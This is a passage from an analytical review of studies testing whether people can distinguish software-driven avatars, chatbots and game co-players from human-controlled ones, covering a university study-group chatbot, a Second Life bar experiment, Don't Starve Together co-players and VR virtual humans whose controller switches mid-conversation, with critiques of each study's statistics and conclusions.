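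Counting silence as a pass is also too easy a standard. Nobody volunteered that any of the real students was software, so the humans scored 100% by the same measure, and a test that everyone passes cannot show how humanlike anyone was. A much worse chatbot might have done just as well, as long as it did not provoke anybody into speaking up.

During the second week's sessions, only three students told the facilitator that they had found the chatbot, and one of them had picked the wrong group member. In the questionnaire afterwards, all the others identified it correctly. Each student had four or five candidates to choose from, so guessing would have been right only 20% to 25% of the time. The chatbot's pass rate thus fell from 100% in the first week to close to zero in the second, when the researchers warned students about it and then asked them to identify it.

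Savin-Baden and colleagues also write that few students detected the chatbot and that some still took it for an overseas student in the second week, which is hard to reconcile with some of this evidence. Perhaps these students changed their minds when a questionnaire asked them to name somebody. They do not report how many students returned for the second week, so "all the others" may be a small group. The warning is also not the only possible cause of the change, since the students had by then spent up to three hours with a chatbot. The researchers could not check this by reversing the order of the weeks, because students warned in the first week would still remember the warning in the second.

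### Three kinds of realism

The two chatbot tests set different standards from a contest like BotPrize. *Evaluating Realism for Virtual Supporting Characters* (Skorupski, McCoy and colleagues, 2012) provides terms for describing the difference. It divides the realism of software characters into three kinds according to what goes on in the user's mind.

The concept of believability comes from animation and drama. A believable character doesn't have to fool users, who know it is a representation, or don't care, and go along with it anyway, as an audience does with a cartoon. Turing Test realism is much more demanding, because the character has to convince a sceptical person who is trying to expose it. Supporting-character realism, which Skorupski and colleagues introduced, applies to background characters who have only light contact with the user. Such a character succeeds if the user never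 thinks to ask who controls it.

Skorupski and colleagues were interested in using software avatars for training. A trainee police officer or nurse may need to practise in a street or ward full of people, and an organisation cannot hire a human to control each one. If software could run the crowd convincingly, human trainers would need to take over only the characters that the trainee talked to at length or in detail. The researchers doubted that enough realism to pass a Turing Test would be useful for this, because they thought it would require a complete artificial model of a human being. Language models have since passed Turing Tests with text conversations of five and fifteen minutes, as UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports, but background characters still do not need to withstand questioning.

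The Worcester chatbot achieved something like supporting-character realism in its first week but failed a Turing-style test in its second. As a member of a five-person study group, it had a more prominent role than the supporting roles Skorupski and colleagues had in mind.

Supporting-character realism is hard to measure because asking users whether an avatar is a person makes them consider a question that isn't supposed to occur to them. Skorupski and colleagues therefore looked for signs of it in how people behaved towards the avatars.

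### An evening in a virtual bar

The researchers bought a bar from a seller in Second Life and furnished it with sofas, dartboards and a dance stage. Each participant entered it alone as a student on a first visit. Chat and voice were off, and loud dance music plausibly explained why nobody could talk. People could walk, face one another, dance, sit, gesture, and hand over drinks. Participants received a list of social tasks, such as finding the shyest customer or getting someone to buy them a drink, so they would have to interact with every avatar in the room.

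Eight avatars were already in the bar when the participants arrived. The research team's cast controlled three of them, two regulars and a "Spring Breaker", an extrovert who is always dancing and pulling others in. Software controlled the other five. Three of these were the prototypes that the study was meant to test, and they played a regular, a Spring Breaker and a waiter. Their system tracked the position, role, movements and gestures of everyone in the bar and could carry out several behaviours at once. The researchers had modelled them on recordings of humans playing such roles in an earlier round with seven participants. The last two were simple scripted bots, which worked through lists of actions with some random variation in content and timing. One played a friendly but passive customer and the other a wallflower who keeps to the edge of the room.

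Twenty-four people took part in the main study, 20 of them men. Half spent 12 minutes in the bar and half spent 24 minutes. The software logged everyone's position and direction. Afterwards, the participants answered 17 questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, about co-presence, the sense of being with another person.

| Measure | Result | How the avatar itself affects it |
|---|---|---|
| How directly the participant's avatar faced the other avatar | Most directly for human-driven avatars, then the prototypes, then the scripted bots | An avatar that steps in front of the participant improves its own score |
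| How directly the two avatars faced each other | Same order | Half of the measure is the avatar's own direction |
| Distance between the two | Prototypes closer than scripted bots, with the prototype Spring Breaker closer than any human-driven avatar nearly all the time | Either one can approach |
| Gestures towards the avatar | No significant difference between human-driven avatars and prototypes; both differed from scripted bots | A gesture counted as meant for the nearest avatar that was facing the participant |
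| Co-presence | Prototypes 4.18, human-driven avatars 3.88, scripted bots 3.64; differences not significant | A livelier character may feel more present |

Skorupski and colleagues concluded that their prototypes came closer to the human-driven avatars than to the scripted bots on every measure except co-presence. This fairly describes what happened in the bar, but it does not mean that participants took the prototypes for people.

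### From behaviour to belief

The problem is clearest with distance, because when a participant's avatar and another avatar stand a metre apart, either may have approached the other. The researchers had programmed the prototype Spring Breaker to try to dance with everybody, so it came close to people whatever they thought of it. They attribute its closeness to this aggressive sociability, which they planned to tone down. A log of positions could in principle separate the participant's movements from the other avatar's, and only the participant's movements could be evidence of what the participant believed.

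The researchers' method of counting gestures has a similar fault. If a participant waved at nobody in particular, or at a friendly regular across the room, the wave would have counted towards whichever avatar was nearest and facing the right way. An avatar that often approached people and turned towards them would collect such gestures automatically. The prototype Spring Breaker received significantly more gestures than any other avatar in the bar.

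The scripted bots were also at a disadvantage, however good the software was, because they played the two passive roles. A wallflower stays at the edge of the room by definition, so a human playing one properly would also have ended up far from the participant and received few gestures. The results therefore mix the effect of the controller with the effect of the role. The earlier round was fairer because it had both a human and a scripted version of the wallflower and of the waiter, and the researchers again found that participants behaved differently towards the software. But that round had only seven participants, and the paper gives no figures for it.

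Even a reliable difference in distance would be hard to interpret. Skorupski and colleagues cite earlier work by Jeremy Bailenson that found people move closer to less realistic figures. If that held in the bar, the participants' closeness to the prototypes would suggest the prototypes were less realistic, and the scripted bots, which participants kept furthest away from, would be the most realistic. The researchers avoided this problem by taking the human-driven avatars as the standard and asking which other avatars had the most similar distances. That is a sensible way to judge an imitation, but it doesn't use distance as a sign of what participants believed.

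The differences are probably also less certain than they appear in the paper. The test statistic for distance, which compares the variation between types of avatar with the remaining variation, is 1,968, while the one for gestures is about 11. Such a large value from 24 people suggests that the analysis treated every logged moment as a separate observation. Two positions a second apart in the same visit are nearly the same observation, so counting both makes a result look more certain than it is.

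Co-presence is closer to a measure of whether participants believed an avatar was human, because one of the questions was whether the experience had been like interacting with a person. The prototypes scored higher than the humans on co-presence, but the result was not significant. With only 24 participants, the study had about an even chance of detecting a difference of the size it found, so this result does not show that the three types felt alike. The role an avatar played did make a significant difference, and the prototype Spring Breaker scored especially high. Participants seem to have been rating how lively the avatars were. The sociable AI co-player in *Don't Starve Together* may have benefited in the same way.

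Nobody asked the participants whether they thought each avatar was controlled by a person or by software, although asking at the end would not have affected the other results. *Interviewing Suspects with Avatars* shows one way to ask. Its participants completed five statements, such as who they thought had controlled the figure and who had chosen its questions, on a scale from 1 (human) to 7 (computer). The average was 3.52, near the middle, but individual scores ranged from 1 to 7. Measures of distance and gaze would not have shown this wide disagreement.

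In the debriefing after the bar study, one participant described all eight avatars as types familiar from high school, from the person who starts dancing with you at once to the one who refuses even to look at you. The participant thus gave personalities to the two scripted bots as well, just as people had to the Worcester chatbot. The same participant called the avatars "believable characters" but had wondered at one point "if someone was actually playing the people". This suggests that, for this participant at least, the avatars were believable but fell short of supporting-character realism, because the question of who controlled them still came up.

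Response rates, like distance, are weak evidence of whether residents take an avatar for a person. *A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods* (2018) describes an experiment by Hasler and colleagues in which a human-driven avatar and a software-driven one interviewed residents of Second Life for a survey. The software got a slightly lower response rate, but Hasler and colleagues thought it good enough to serve as a research assistant. Residents may answer because the interviewer seems to be a person, or because the questions are interesting and they have nothing better to do, just as people fill in web forms without supposing that anyone is behind them.

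### Signs of a person at the controls

Skorupski and colleagues understood that a human-driven avatar moves like a puppet operated with a keyboard and mouse, rather than like a human. In Second Life the avatar's head follows the mouse pointer, so when a user moves the pointer to the menu to choose a wave, the head turns towards nothing in particular before the arm goes up. Users turn their avatars in occasional, imprecise jerks. They also respond late, because they have to notice a gesture, decide what to do and find the right button.

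The researchers built prototypes that turned imprecisely, waited before responding to a gesture, and moved their heads as if a user were moving the mouse to the gesture list. These faults make an avatar behave more like a person at a computer than a person in a bar, which is the better target if the aim is to pass as another user. An animator who wanted a lifelike character would remove them. The judges in the navigation studies faced the same ambiguity about what counts as humanlike.

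It is unknown whether the imitation helped, because every version of the prototypes included it. It can only have worked on people who knew what the quirks meant. Someone who has often used the gesture menu may recognise the sideways glance that goes with it, but a newcomer just sees an avatar staring at the wall. Participants in the bar also had trouble telling whether others had noticed their gestures, and found the avatars' reactions hard to understand. Delays may have contributed, and the human-driven avatars had them too, so a person working through a clumsy interface can easily look like bad software.

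*React to This (RTT)* proposes a test of the judgement missing from the bar study. A judge interacts without words for one minute with an embodied agent (a machine or figure with a body), then decides whether a person was operating it remotely or it was acting by itself. An autonomous agent passes if the judge thinks it was remotely operated. The test therefore compares the agent with a person using remote controls, including any awkwardness the controls cause, rather than with a person who is physically present.

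In conversation, the Worcester students judged mostly by whether a remark followed from what had been said before. Asked which signs had helped them find the chatbot, 88% agreed that it was important that its messages did not relate to what the previous person had said, and 75% that it seldom referred to what others were saying. Its repetition and lack of opinions also helped them identify it. When it did refer back to something a student had said, students began to doubt that it was the chatbot. Spelling, sentence length and complexity mattered less, although some students had found its grammar too correct. The researchers recommended giving future versions local slang, jokes, and small talk about travel, accommodation and assessments, which students at the same university have in common.

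These signs don't stay useful for long. Slang and typing errors are easy to add, and language models now follow a conversation well enough to remove the sign that the students found most useful. The 2012 bar study showed that delays and wandering head movements are just as easy to program.

### Software with its own account

The people in these tests had good reason to assume they were dealing with humans, because very few avatars in Second Life were software when Burden made his proposal, and students do not expect a chatbot in their study group. In *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet*, Neumann, Reichenberger and Ziegler (2009) nevertheless saw a practical need for such tests in online role-playing games and in worlds like Second Life, which they thought would also be useful places to run them.

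Software residents have since become easier to make. *NPCs*, a technical guide to language-model characters in Second Life, describes how the makers open a Second Life account for each character, connect it to MySmartBots, a service for creating and managing such characters, and use ChatGPT-4 for its dialogue and personality. They call the characters NPCs, but each one enters the world through its own account, as a human resident does. In March 2024, the forum user sirhc DeSantis reported in the thread *AI NPCs* that Linden Lab was working with the company Convai to bring conversational AI characters into Second Life. One reply in the thread expressed concern that starting newcomers off with an NPC companion would distort their impressions.

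## Human and AI co-players in Don't Starve Together

The avatars were silent in both the Second Life bar experiment and the George Mason University experiment, but only the George Mason participants were asked who they thought was controlling the avatars. *Behavioral Cues of Humanness in Complex Environments* reports the answers of 66 students after half an hour of play. Of these, 22 played with another student, 22 with a simple AI, and 22 with an AI that the researchers had built to be sociable.

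### The game and the players

The two players share a wilderness seen from above. They gather food and wood, make tools, and need a light source at night. They can hunt together, give each other things, fight, or stay apart, and a map shows where each of them is. The researchers changed the game so that nobody could die, but didn't tell the players. They also added a permanently lit home base where the two were likely to meet.

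None of the students had played the game before. After five minutes of practice, they left the computer while an experimenter brought in the co-player. They could treat the co-player however they liked, and they knew in advance what question they would be asked. Human co-players sat on a different floor and had the same instructions, so each player was judging the other. In a pilot, the researchers told the human to play much as the AI did and allowed only 15 minutes, which made the task harder.

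The experiment started with 83 students, but the researchers dropped 17 because of technical faults or incomplete data. The faults included AI co-players that kept running into a wall or stood still for more than half the session. The results therefore describe the two AIs when they were working properly. These exclusions probably raised the pass rates, since judges at BotPrize had treated getting stuck as a sure sign of a bot.

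### How the two AIs chose their actions

The simple AI followed a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions that a program checks repeatedly to decide what to do next. The tree imitated things that people do in the game, without an overall goal connecting them, and the AI learned nothing as it played. It never started a social exchange and only reacted to what the participant did. It fought back if the participant attacked it, joined in if the participant was fighting a creature nearby, and returned gifts after a random delay of up to a few minutes, by which time the participant could be far away. It did not detect when the participant chased it or bumped into it.

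The social AI had two parts. One was a new behaviour tree, based on what participants had said about how people play. It combined the avatar's health, hunger and supplies into a "neediness score" and selected actions that would help the avatar survive. For example, the avatar collected only valuable items that it was short of, and the AI assessed whether to fight creatures that could fight back.

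The other part decided how to treat the participant. It was a partially observable Markov decision process, a method of choosing actions when something important is hidden, in this case what the other player intends. It worked in a cycle:

1. The AI classed what the participant did as cooperative or competitive.
2. It updated a table of rewards for each combination of moves. The participant had two moves, to cooperate or compete, and the AI had a third, to wait and evaluate, which made six combinations. The starting values favoured mutual cooperation.
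3. It simulated possible sequences of its own moves and the participant's.
4. It took the action with the highest expected reward, and the cycle began again.

The social AI could therefore start an exchange, and could switch from helping the participant to competing with them if their behaviour changed the rewards. Participants saw the AI's actions but not the table that determined them.

### The verdicts

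| Co-player | Judged human | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 10 of 22 | 45% | 27% to 65% |
| Social AI | 7 of 22 | 32% | 16% to 53% |
| Simple AI | 5 of 22 | 23% | 10% to 43% |

The researchers calculated accuracy by pairing the human group with each AI group in turn. Accuracy was 61% for humans and simple AIs and 57% for humans and social AIs, neither significantly above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had predicted that participants would recognise the simple AI and find the social AI harder to recognise. The verdicts do not confirm the first prediction. The researchers consider the second supported, but both accuracy figures include verdicts on the same 22 human co-players, and they differ by only two verdicts.

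Groups of 22 are too small for this question. If the true rates matched those in the table, an experiment would need about 65 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between humans and the simple AI, and about 200 per group for the difference between humans and the social AI.

The groups also differed in ways unrelated to the co-player. Most of the social AI sessions took place a few months after the others because that AI took longer to stabilize. When one student of a pair didn't show up, the researchers moved the other to an AI group, so the assignment was not entirely random.

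The paper suggests that the social AI might be considered to have passed the Turing test, since 32% of its partners judged it human, above the 30% threshold. If one fewer partner had done so, the share would have been 27%. The threshold also fits poorly here because it comes from Turing's forecast about a game in which the judge compares a machine with a person. The more relevant comparison is with the real humans, 45% of whom were judged human.

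### Sensitivity and bias

The human recognition rate is 10/22, or 0.455, and its z value is −0.114. The pass rates of 5/22 and 7/22 have z values of −0.748 and −0.473. The formulas for sensitivity and bias then give:

| | Sensitivity, d′ | Bias, c |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and simple AI | −0.114 + 0.748 = 0.63 | (0.114 + 0.748) / 2 = 0.43 |
| Humans and social AI | −0.114 + 0.473 = 0.36 | (0.114 + 0.473) / 2 = 0.29 |

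Both sensitivities are well below the 1.3 of the first BotPrize, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to 1.4 for the simple AI and from about −0.4 to 1.1 for the social AI. The participants may have been guessing, or nearly as good as the BotPrize judges.

The positive values of c mean that participants leaned towards "AI". Across the experiment, they answered "AI" 44 times and "human" 22 times, which matched the real mix of co-players, although nobody had told them what it was. They were right in 42 of 66 cases, or 64%. Someone who always answered "AI" would have been right 67% of the time.

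*Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* (2025) reports much the same result in a different kind of game. Players knew that four of the seven others were bots, and they labelled 56.7% correctly. The paper gives the chance score as 57.1%, which a player would get by labelling all seven as bots. Picking four at random as the bots would average only 51%, so the players may have had a slight ability to tell bots from humans. However, only eight people took part, all experienced at the game.

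### Humans mistaken for AI

Twelve of the 22 students with a human co-player decided they had been playing with an AI. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* calls this kind of mistake the confederate effect, after the hidden humans, or confederates, in text-based Turing tests. The George Mason researchers suggest that the lack of conversation made the co-players seem less human. Bennett and Weiss later gave an AI co-player in the same game a voice, but a person still controlled its in-game actions (Bennett, Weiss and colleagues, 2022, *Exploring Data-Driven Components of Socially Intelligent AI through Cooperative Game Paradigms*).

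People make the same mistake in text chat, so silence cannot be the whole explanation. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), unwarned participants labelled 30.8% of their AI teammates and 27.6% of their human teammates as AI. The paper's figures for human teammates are identical to those in Yan and Jin's group-chat study, so the two very probably draw on the same sessions and should not be counted as separate evidence.

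In *Don't Starve Together*, the participants' inexperience probably made it harder to tell human co-players from AI ones. A person with five minutes of practice may stand still to read a menu, wander aimlessly or leave useful things on the ground. One participant answered "AI" because the co-player "didn't collect the logs after the trees were cut down", and three of the students with human co-players made a complaint of this kind. Experienced players might behave in more recognisably human ways, and might also be better at recognising a beginner.

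Making both students judges may have added to the problem. A student who hangs back to observe a possible AI will look to the other student like an AI that takes no interest in people. Two students who kept apart therefore gave each other the same reason to answer "AI", so the 22 verdicts on humans are not fully independent. The interval of 27% to 65% for the human recognition rate is probably somewhat too narrow as a result.

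### What the same error rates would mean elsewhere

How far a verdict can be trusted depends on the share of avatars that are AI-driven, as two hypothetical worlds show. Each world has 1,000 avatars, and its judges have the same error rates as the students who met humans and social AIs. Nobody has measured these rates in an actual world of this kind.

In the first world, 100 avatars are AI-driven and 900 are human-driven. The judges call 68 of the AI-driven avatars and 491 of the human-driven ones AI. Only about 12% of the avatars they call AI are AI-driven, hardly more than the 10% they would find by picking at random. A moderator who removed every player who seemed artificial would remove more than half of the human players.

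In the second world, 750 avatars are AI-driven and 250 are human-driven, as might happen in a match that an operator has filled with bots. The judges are as suspicious as those in the first world. They call 239 of the AI-driven avatars human, along with 114 of the human-driven ones, so about 68% of the avatars they call human are AI-driven.

### The reasons participants gave

After giving a verdict, each participant explained it in an interview, and two raters sorted the explanations. The table shows how often participants gave each of the five most common reasons, first by their verdict and then by whether the co-player was actually human or AI.

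| Reason | Answered "human" | Answered "AI" | Human co-player | Simple AI | Social AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little social interaction | 19% | 41% | 33% | 45% | 23% |
| Movement | 10% | 27% | 14% | 36% | 14% |
| Co-player did interact | 43% | 7% | 24% | 14% | 18% |
| Too little interaction with the surroundings | 5% | 25% | 14% | 18% | 23% |
| Random or unpredictable behaviour | 5% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 32% |

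Social engagement had the clearest link to whether participants judged a co-player to be human or AI. Of the people who answered "human", 43% mentioned that the co-player had interacted with them, for instance by helping to chase a rabbit, compared with 7% of those who answered "AI". But engagement was a poor sign of whether the co-player really was human. Participants mentioned it about as often for the social AI as for humans, and they complained of too little interaction more often with humans than with the social AI. The researchers point out that many of the students interacted little themselves and still assumed that a human would try to.

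Of the five reasons, only unpredictability was significantly linked to what the co-player really was. Every participant who mentioned it had played with the social AI, and one said that their co-player "would attack for no reason". The paper reports 11 mentions of unpredictability, but its percentages correspond to seven people. If seven is correct, six of them answered "AI" and one "human", compared with nine and six of the social AI's other 15 partners. Unpredictability may have helped a few people answer correctly, but most of the social AI's partners did not mention it.

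The attacks may have followed from the AI's table of rewards and seemed random only because participants could not see it. Aggression alone doesn't show that an avatar is AI-driven. At BotPrize it was a sign of a human player, and in *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* some humans attacked far more than the bots. How people interpret unpredictable behaviour also seems to depend on how capable the player looks. Tulk Jesso (2020), the lead researcher of the George Mason experiment, found in the dissertation *The Effect of Perceived Competence, Predictability and Context of Interaction* that more competent players seemed more humanlike, and that the relation between predictability and humanlikeness changed with perceived competence.

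Participants made little use of another visible difference, the distance their co-player kept from them. The simple AI stayed an average of 41 centimetres away on the monitor, with a standard deviation of 6 across sessions, while human co-players averaged 110 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 53. If the distances were roughly normally distributed, labelling any co-player with an average below 55 centimetres as AI would have separated the simple AI from humans correctly about nine times in ten. Such a rule is easy to devise afterwards, and each participant met only one co-player and had nothing to compare it with. Still, the difference shows that the simple AI did not play like a person, even though participants could not reliably tell the two apart.

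The distances also limited what participants could notice. An ordinary monitor is much less than 110 centimetres wide, so a human co-player must often have been off the screen and visible only as an icon on the map. The simple AI was usually close enough to watch, which may be why participants commented more on its movement.

### Reciprocity

The game's log offers a check on what participants said about engagement, because it recorded gifts, attacks, and joint hunts and fights. The researchers compared the number that the participant started, p, with the number that the co-player started, c:

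scored difference = (p − c) / ((p + c) / 2)

If a participant starts six interactions and the co-player four, the score is 2/5, or 40%. A negative score means that the co-player started more. The average was −34% for the social AI, +18% for the simple AI and +16% for humans, so the social AI started interactions far more readily than the other two. Co-players whom participants judged to be human averaged −9%, which fits the idea that people expect a human to start the interaction, but the difference from those judged to be AI was just short of statistical significance.

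The +16% for humans is suspicious. Each student in that group was both a participant and somebody's co-player, so an interaction that counted as p for one should have counted as c for the other, and the scores of a complete pair should cancel out. The way the researchers counted gifts may explain part of the discrepancy. Many students dropped a gift beside the other avatar instead of using the game's "give" function, and the researchers left such gifts out when counting what participants had received from humans. Human co-players were probably more generous than the recorded figures indicate.

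A laboratory experiment gives firmer evidence that people treat reciprocity as a sign of a human. In *A Non-Verbal Turing Test* (Pfeiffer, Timmermans and colleagues, 2011), participants sat in front of an animated face that could react to where they looked. Six times in a row, the participant looked at one of two squares, and the face either followed their gaze or looked at the other square. The participant then said whether the person across the room or a computer had been controlling the eyes. A computer always controlled them, and it varied how many times the face followed the participant's gaze, from none to six. Because no human ever controlled the eyes, the experiment shows what persuades people that they are interacting with a human, but not how accurately they can tell.

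When participants believed that the other person knew nothing of their task, they answered "human" more often the more the face followed their gaze. When the experimenters introduced that person as cooperative, a face that always looked away also seemed more human than one that mixed its reactions, apparently because a helpful partner might use any consistent response as a signal. When the person was introduced as competitive, the amount of following made no reliable difference. The first two patterns persisted when participants added up numbers during the task, so Pfeiffer and colleagues think the expectation works largely without deliberate reasoning.

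Players of *Don't Starve Together* had no such introduction, and the game lets them befriend or rob each other. A co-player who took all the berries could have been a competitive human, a clumsy beginner or an AI. If people expect reciprocity from a partner they know nothing about, a student who quietly focused on surviving would have been harder to recognise as human.

Timing may matter as much as returning the favour. Barone, Bedia and Gomila (2020), in *A Minimal Turing Test*, argue that people experience an interaction when each side's actions visibly depend on the other's within a very short time. The simple AI's return gifts could arrive minutes later, which would hardly meet that condition. *React to This (RTT)* describes a small study in which speed also came up. Its 20 participants interacted without words with several characters, including a human figure, a penguin, a fish and a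 robot. Eight suspected that a person was operating at least one of them. Four picked the human figure because it reacted most and responded quickly. One participant thought the robot was the least likely to be operated by a person because it reacted little and performed poorly overall.

### Trust and the "real person" rating

Before giving a verdict, participants rated how much the co-player seemed like a "real person" and how much they trusted it. The paper describes the scale as running to 10 in one place and to 7 in another. It probably ran to 10, because co-players judged human had an average "real person" rating of 6.8 with a standard deviation of 2.0, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 7. If so, the averages for all three types of co-player were around or below the middle of the scale.

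The social AI averaged 5.1 on this rating, humans 5.0 and the simple AI 3.3. The simple AI scored significantly lower than the other two, which is the experiment's best evidence that participants noticed something different about it. If the ratings had depended only on whether participants judged the co-player to be human or AI, the social AI would have averaged about 4.4 and the simple AI about 4.1. Some participants must have answered "AI" and still found the social AI fairly lifelike. They may have taken "real person" to mean something like "has intentions of its own", and could then have rated the social AI highly for helping and attacking on its own initiative without believing that a student controlled it.

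The social AI seemed real, but participants trusted it less than human co-players, with an average trust rating of 2.4 against 4.1. Whether they had judged the co-player to be human or AI made no significant difference to trust, so they were more likely reacting to how it behaved, including the attacks, than to what they thought it was.

The group chats, which involved many more people, showed a similar pattern. Yan and colleagues made some AI teammates supportive and others contrarian. A single contrarian AI in a group of three lowered people's sense that it was safe to speak up by about two thirds of a standard deviation, compared with all-human groups. Yet participants' ability to detect AI teammates did not differ significantly between types of group.

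## Virtual humans whose controller changes partway through a VR conversation

Each co-player in *Don't Starve Together* had one controller for the whole session, but an avatar's controller can also change partway through. A trainer can take over a character from software, as the designers of the Second Life bar study hoped, and a person can hand an avatar over to software and leave. Zhang and colleagues cite a proposal for "Dittos", agents that look and sound like a particular person and attend virtual meetings in their place. Users of such systems may form an early belief about who or what controls an avatar and later have reason to revise it.

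In *Supporting Co-Presence in Populated Virtual Environments by Actor Takeover of Animated Characters*, Zhang, Brandstätter and Steed (2023) at University College London (UCL) first tested whether people notice when an actor takes over an animated character. Twenty people visited a virtual café where a barista and two customers repeated recorded movements. In one round, an actor took control of whichever figure the participant was about to approach. In the other, the experimenter triggered a recorded response. Nobody reported noticing a takeover, though the actor usually took over before the participant reached the figure, when the participant had little reason to watch it closely.

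Afterwards the participants said how many of the three figures a person had controlled. They averaged 1.5 for the round with the actor, a human recognition rate of 50%, and 0.75 for the recorded round, a pass rate of 25%. The difference came almost entirely from people who had done the recorded round first, probably because the recordings gave them something to compare the actor with. Zhang and Steed (2025) later added speech in *Single Actor Controlling Multiple Avatars for Social Virtual Realities*, and participants again felt that several people were controlling the characters.

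In the café, the figure's controller had usually changed by the time the participant interacted with the figure. In its November 2026 experiment, the team changed the controller partway through a conversation.

### The four interviews

Twenty-four people each interviewed four virtual humans across a table in a virtual meeting room. They asked each one the same five questions in the same order, without follow-ups. One question, for example, was about a problem the interviewee had recently solved. The virtual humans all played university students and answered in a sentence or two.

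One experimenter gave all the answers. When a person was supposed to be in control, she answered live from a script, wearing a headset that tracked her head, hands, eyes and face. When a computer was supposed to be in control, she pressed a button for each answer, and the figure played a recording of her giving a scripted reply, then returned to a looping idle movement until the next question.

Two of the four conversations had the same controller throughout. In the other two, control passed from computer to human or from human to computer after the second answer. The experimenter matched her pose to the figure's before each switch, and the software blended the two sets of movements over about 0.44 seconds.

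Before each conversation, a second experimenter told the participant whether a person or a computer would control the figure. This information was true at the start, but nobody mentioned that the controller could change. Zhang and colleagues balanced the order of the conditions and paired each one equally often with each appearance and set of answers.

### Ratings after each conversation

The participants took off the headset after each conversation and filled in a questionnaire. The table gives the median ratings, all on scales from 1 to 7.

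| | Always computer | Computer to human | Human to computer | Always human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live answers, out of five | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Perceived controller (7 = "Real Human") | 3.83 | 4.67 | 5.67 | 6.17 |
| Likeability | 4.33 | 5.00 | 4.67 | 6.00 |
| Co-presence | 5.25 | 5.92 | 5.50 | 6.33 |

How human people thought the controller was depended mainly on how the conversation had started. They rated both figures that started under human control as significantly more human than both that started under computer control. The figure that switched from human to computer was therefore rated more human than the one that switched from computer to human, even though the second gave more live answers and had a person in control at the end. Among conversations that started the same way, a switch made no significant difference to the ratings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that perceived control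 stayed anchored to what people had been told and first seen.

However, participants liked a figure significantly more when a person took over from the computer than when the computer stayed in control. They also liked it more when a person stayed in control than when the computer took over. Co-presence scores were significantly higher for the figure controlled by a person throughout than for the one controlled by the computer throughout or the one that switched from person to computer. So people responded to something in the live behaviour without clearly changing their minds about who was in control.

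Likeability and co-presence both rose with the number of live answers, from none to two, three and five. However, the scores for two and three live answers did not differ significantly on either measure, so their order is uncertain. The virtual human with three live answers also gave them at the end, just before the questionnaire, so its higher scores than the one with two could reflect longer human control, more recent human control or chance. Switching at different points in different conversations would help to separate the effects of length and recency.

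### Which theory the ratings support

Zhang and colleagues favour the threshold model, in which belief and behaviour together determine social responses, over the media equation, in which belief plays no part. They point out that the figure people thought most human also received the highest social ratings, and the one they thought least human received the lowest. But social ratings for the two figures whose controller changed followed the amount of live control, not belief.

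The experiment gives good evidence that behaviour matters, because people who had been told the same thing liked the figure more when a person controlled the last three answers. The evidence that belief matters is much weaker, because the announcement always matched the first two answers, so no two conversations combined the same behaviour with different beliefs. The always-human figure may have done best because it gave the most live answers.

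Comparing the always-computer figure with the one that switched from human to computer comes closest to testing the effect of belief. Participants had been told different things about the two figures and rated their controllers very differently, but only two of the five answers were live for one figure and recorded for the other. Neither likeability nor co-presence differed significantly between the figures. The ratings therefore fit the revised media equation, in which behaviour is the deciding factor, about as well as they fit the threshold model.

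### The video review

After the fourth conversation, the experimenter told participants that the virtual human's controller might have changed during any of the four. Participants then reviewed recordings of all four conversations using a slider from "Computer Program" (0) to "Real Human" (1). Zhang and colleagues averaged the slider's position over time, separately for the parts before and after the third question.

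| Median slider value | Always computer | Computer to human | Human to computer | Always human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the third question | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| From the third question on | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Only the always-human conversation showed a significant change between the two parts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may be more sensitive to signs of a human than to signs of a computer, so participants became surer with continued live control but not with continued computer control. They also note that the "computer" was a recording of a person, which gave participants little reason to move the slider towards the computer end.

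The slider's starting position may also explain part of the rise. The slider began at 0.5 in every recording, so the average for the first part includes the time before participants had made up their minds. Someone who moved it to 0.8 after half a minute and left it there would have a higher average in the second part without having become any surer. This effect would be largest in the always-human conversation, where people ended up furthest from the middle. It would also raise the ratings of the figure that switched from human to computer control. Those ratings did rise, even though the controller had changed in the opposite direction. The rise was not significant, but it came fairly close before the correction for testing four conditions (p of about 0.07).

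Comparing conversations that started the same way removes most of this problem. When a person controlled the virtual human at the start, the median rose by about 0.16 if the person stayed in control and by 0.09 if the computer took over. When the computer started in control, the median fell by about 0.06 if it stayed in control and rose by 0.01 if a person took over. In both comparisons, the change in the median was about 0.07 more towards the new controller when there was a switch. Zhang and colleagues did not test these differences, which could easily be due to chance, but they are also consistent with participants slightly updating their judgements.

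### Gestures, eyes, faces and pauses

The table shows how many of the 24 participants, in the explanations they gave during the review, used each cue as evidence of a human or of a computer. Some people appear in both columns because they took the same kind of cue as evidence of a human for one figure and of a computer for another.

| Cue | Evidence of a human | Evidence of a computer |
|---|---|---|
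| Amount of movement | Frequent or continuous: 11 | Little or none: 13 |
| Small or subtle movements | 11 | 4 |
| Fit between gestures and speech, face or emotion | Good fit: 12 | Mismatch: 4 |
| Greeting wave | 10 | 5 |
| Eye contact | Present: 13 | Lacking: 15 |
| Eye movements | Natural: 20 | Absent or unnatural: 11 |
| Facial expression | Smiling: 7 | Absent, weak or unchanging: 8 |
| Pause before an answer | With visible thinking: 19 | Empty or unexplained: 13 |

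Most people agreed on what a human should look like but disagreed about how much of each quality was right. Four took smooth, flexible or detailed movement as a sign of a human, while another participant thought one figure was a bit like a computer because it was "too smooth". Larger gestures suggested a human to four people, but two found them excessive or too sudden. Thirteen wanted eye contact, but three thought a person would sometimes look away. One participant used "tiny motion" as evidence for a human in one case and for a computer in another.

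Some of these people may have been reacting to real differences in timing that they found hard to describe. Others may have interpreted an ambiguous movement to fit what they already believed. Five participants said the announcement could have affected their judgement. One had looked for faulty lip movements after hearing that the figure was computer-controlled. Another thought that believing a human was in control may have made the delays look like thinking.

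The café experiment produced similar disagreements. Its recorded customer clapped to thank participants for pouring milk into a cup, and still clapped if they poured it on the laptop instead. Participants generally thought this unrealistic, since a person would have objected. But one participant who accidentally spilled milk on the table felt the clapping customer was mocking them, which made it seem more real.

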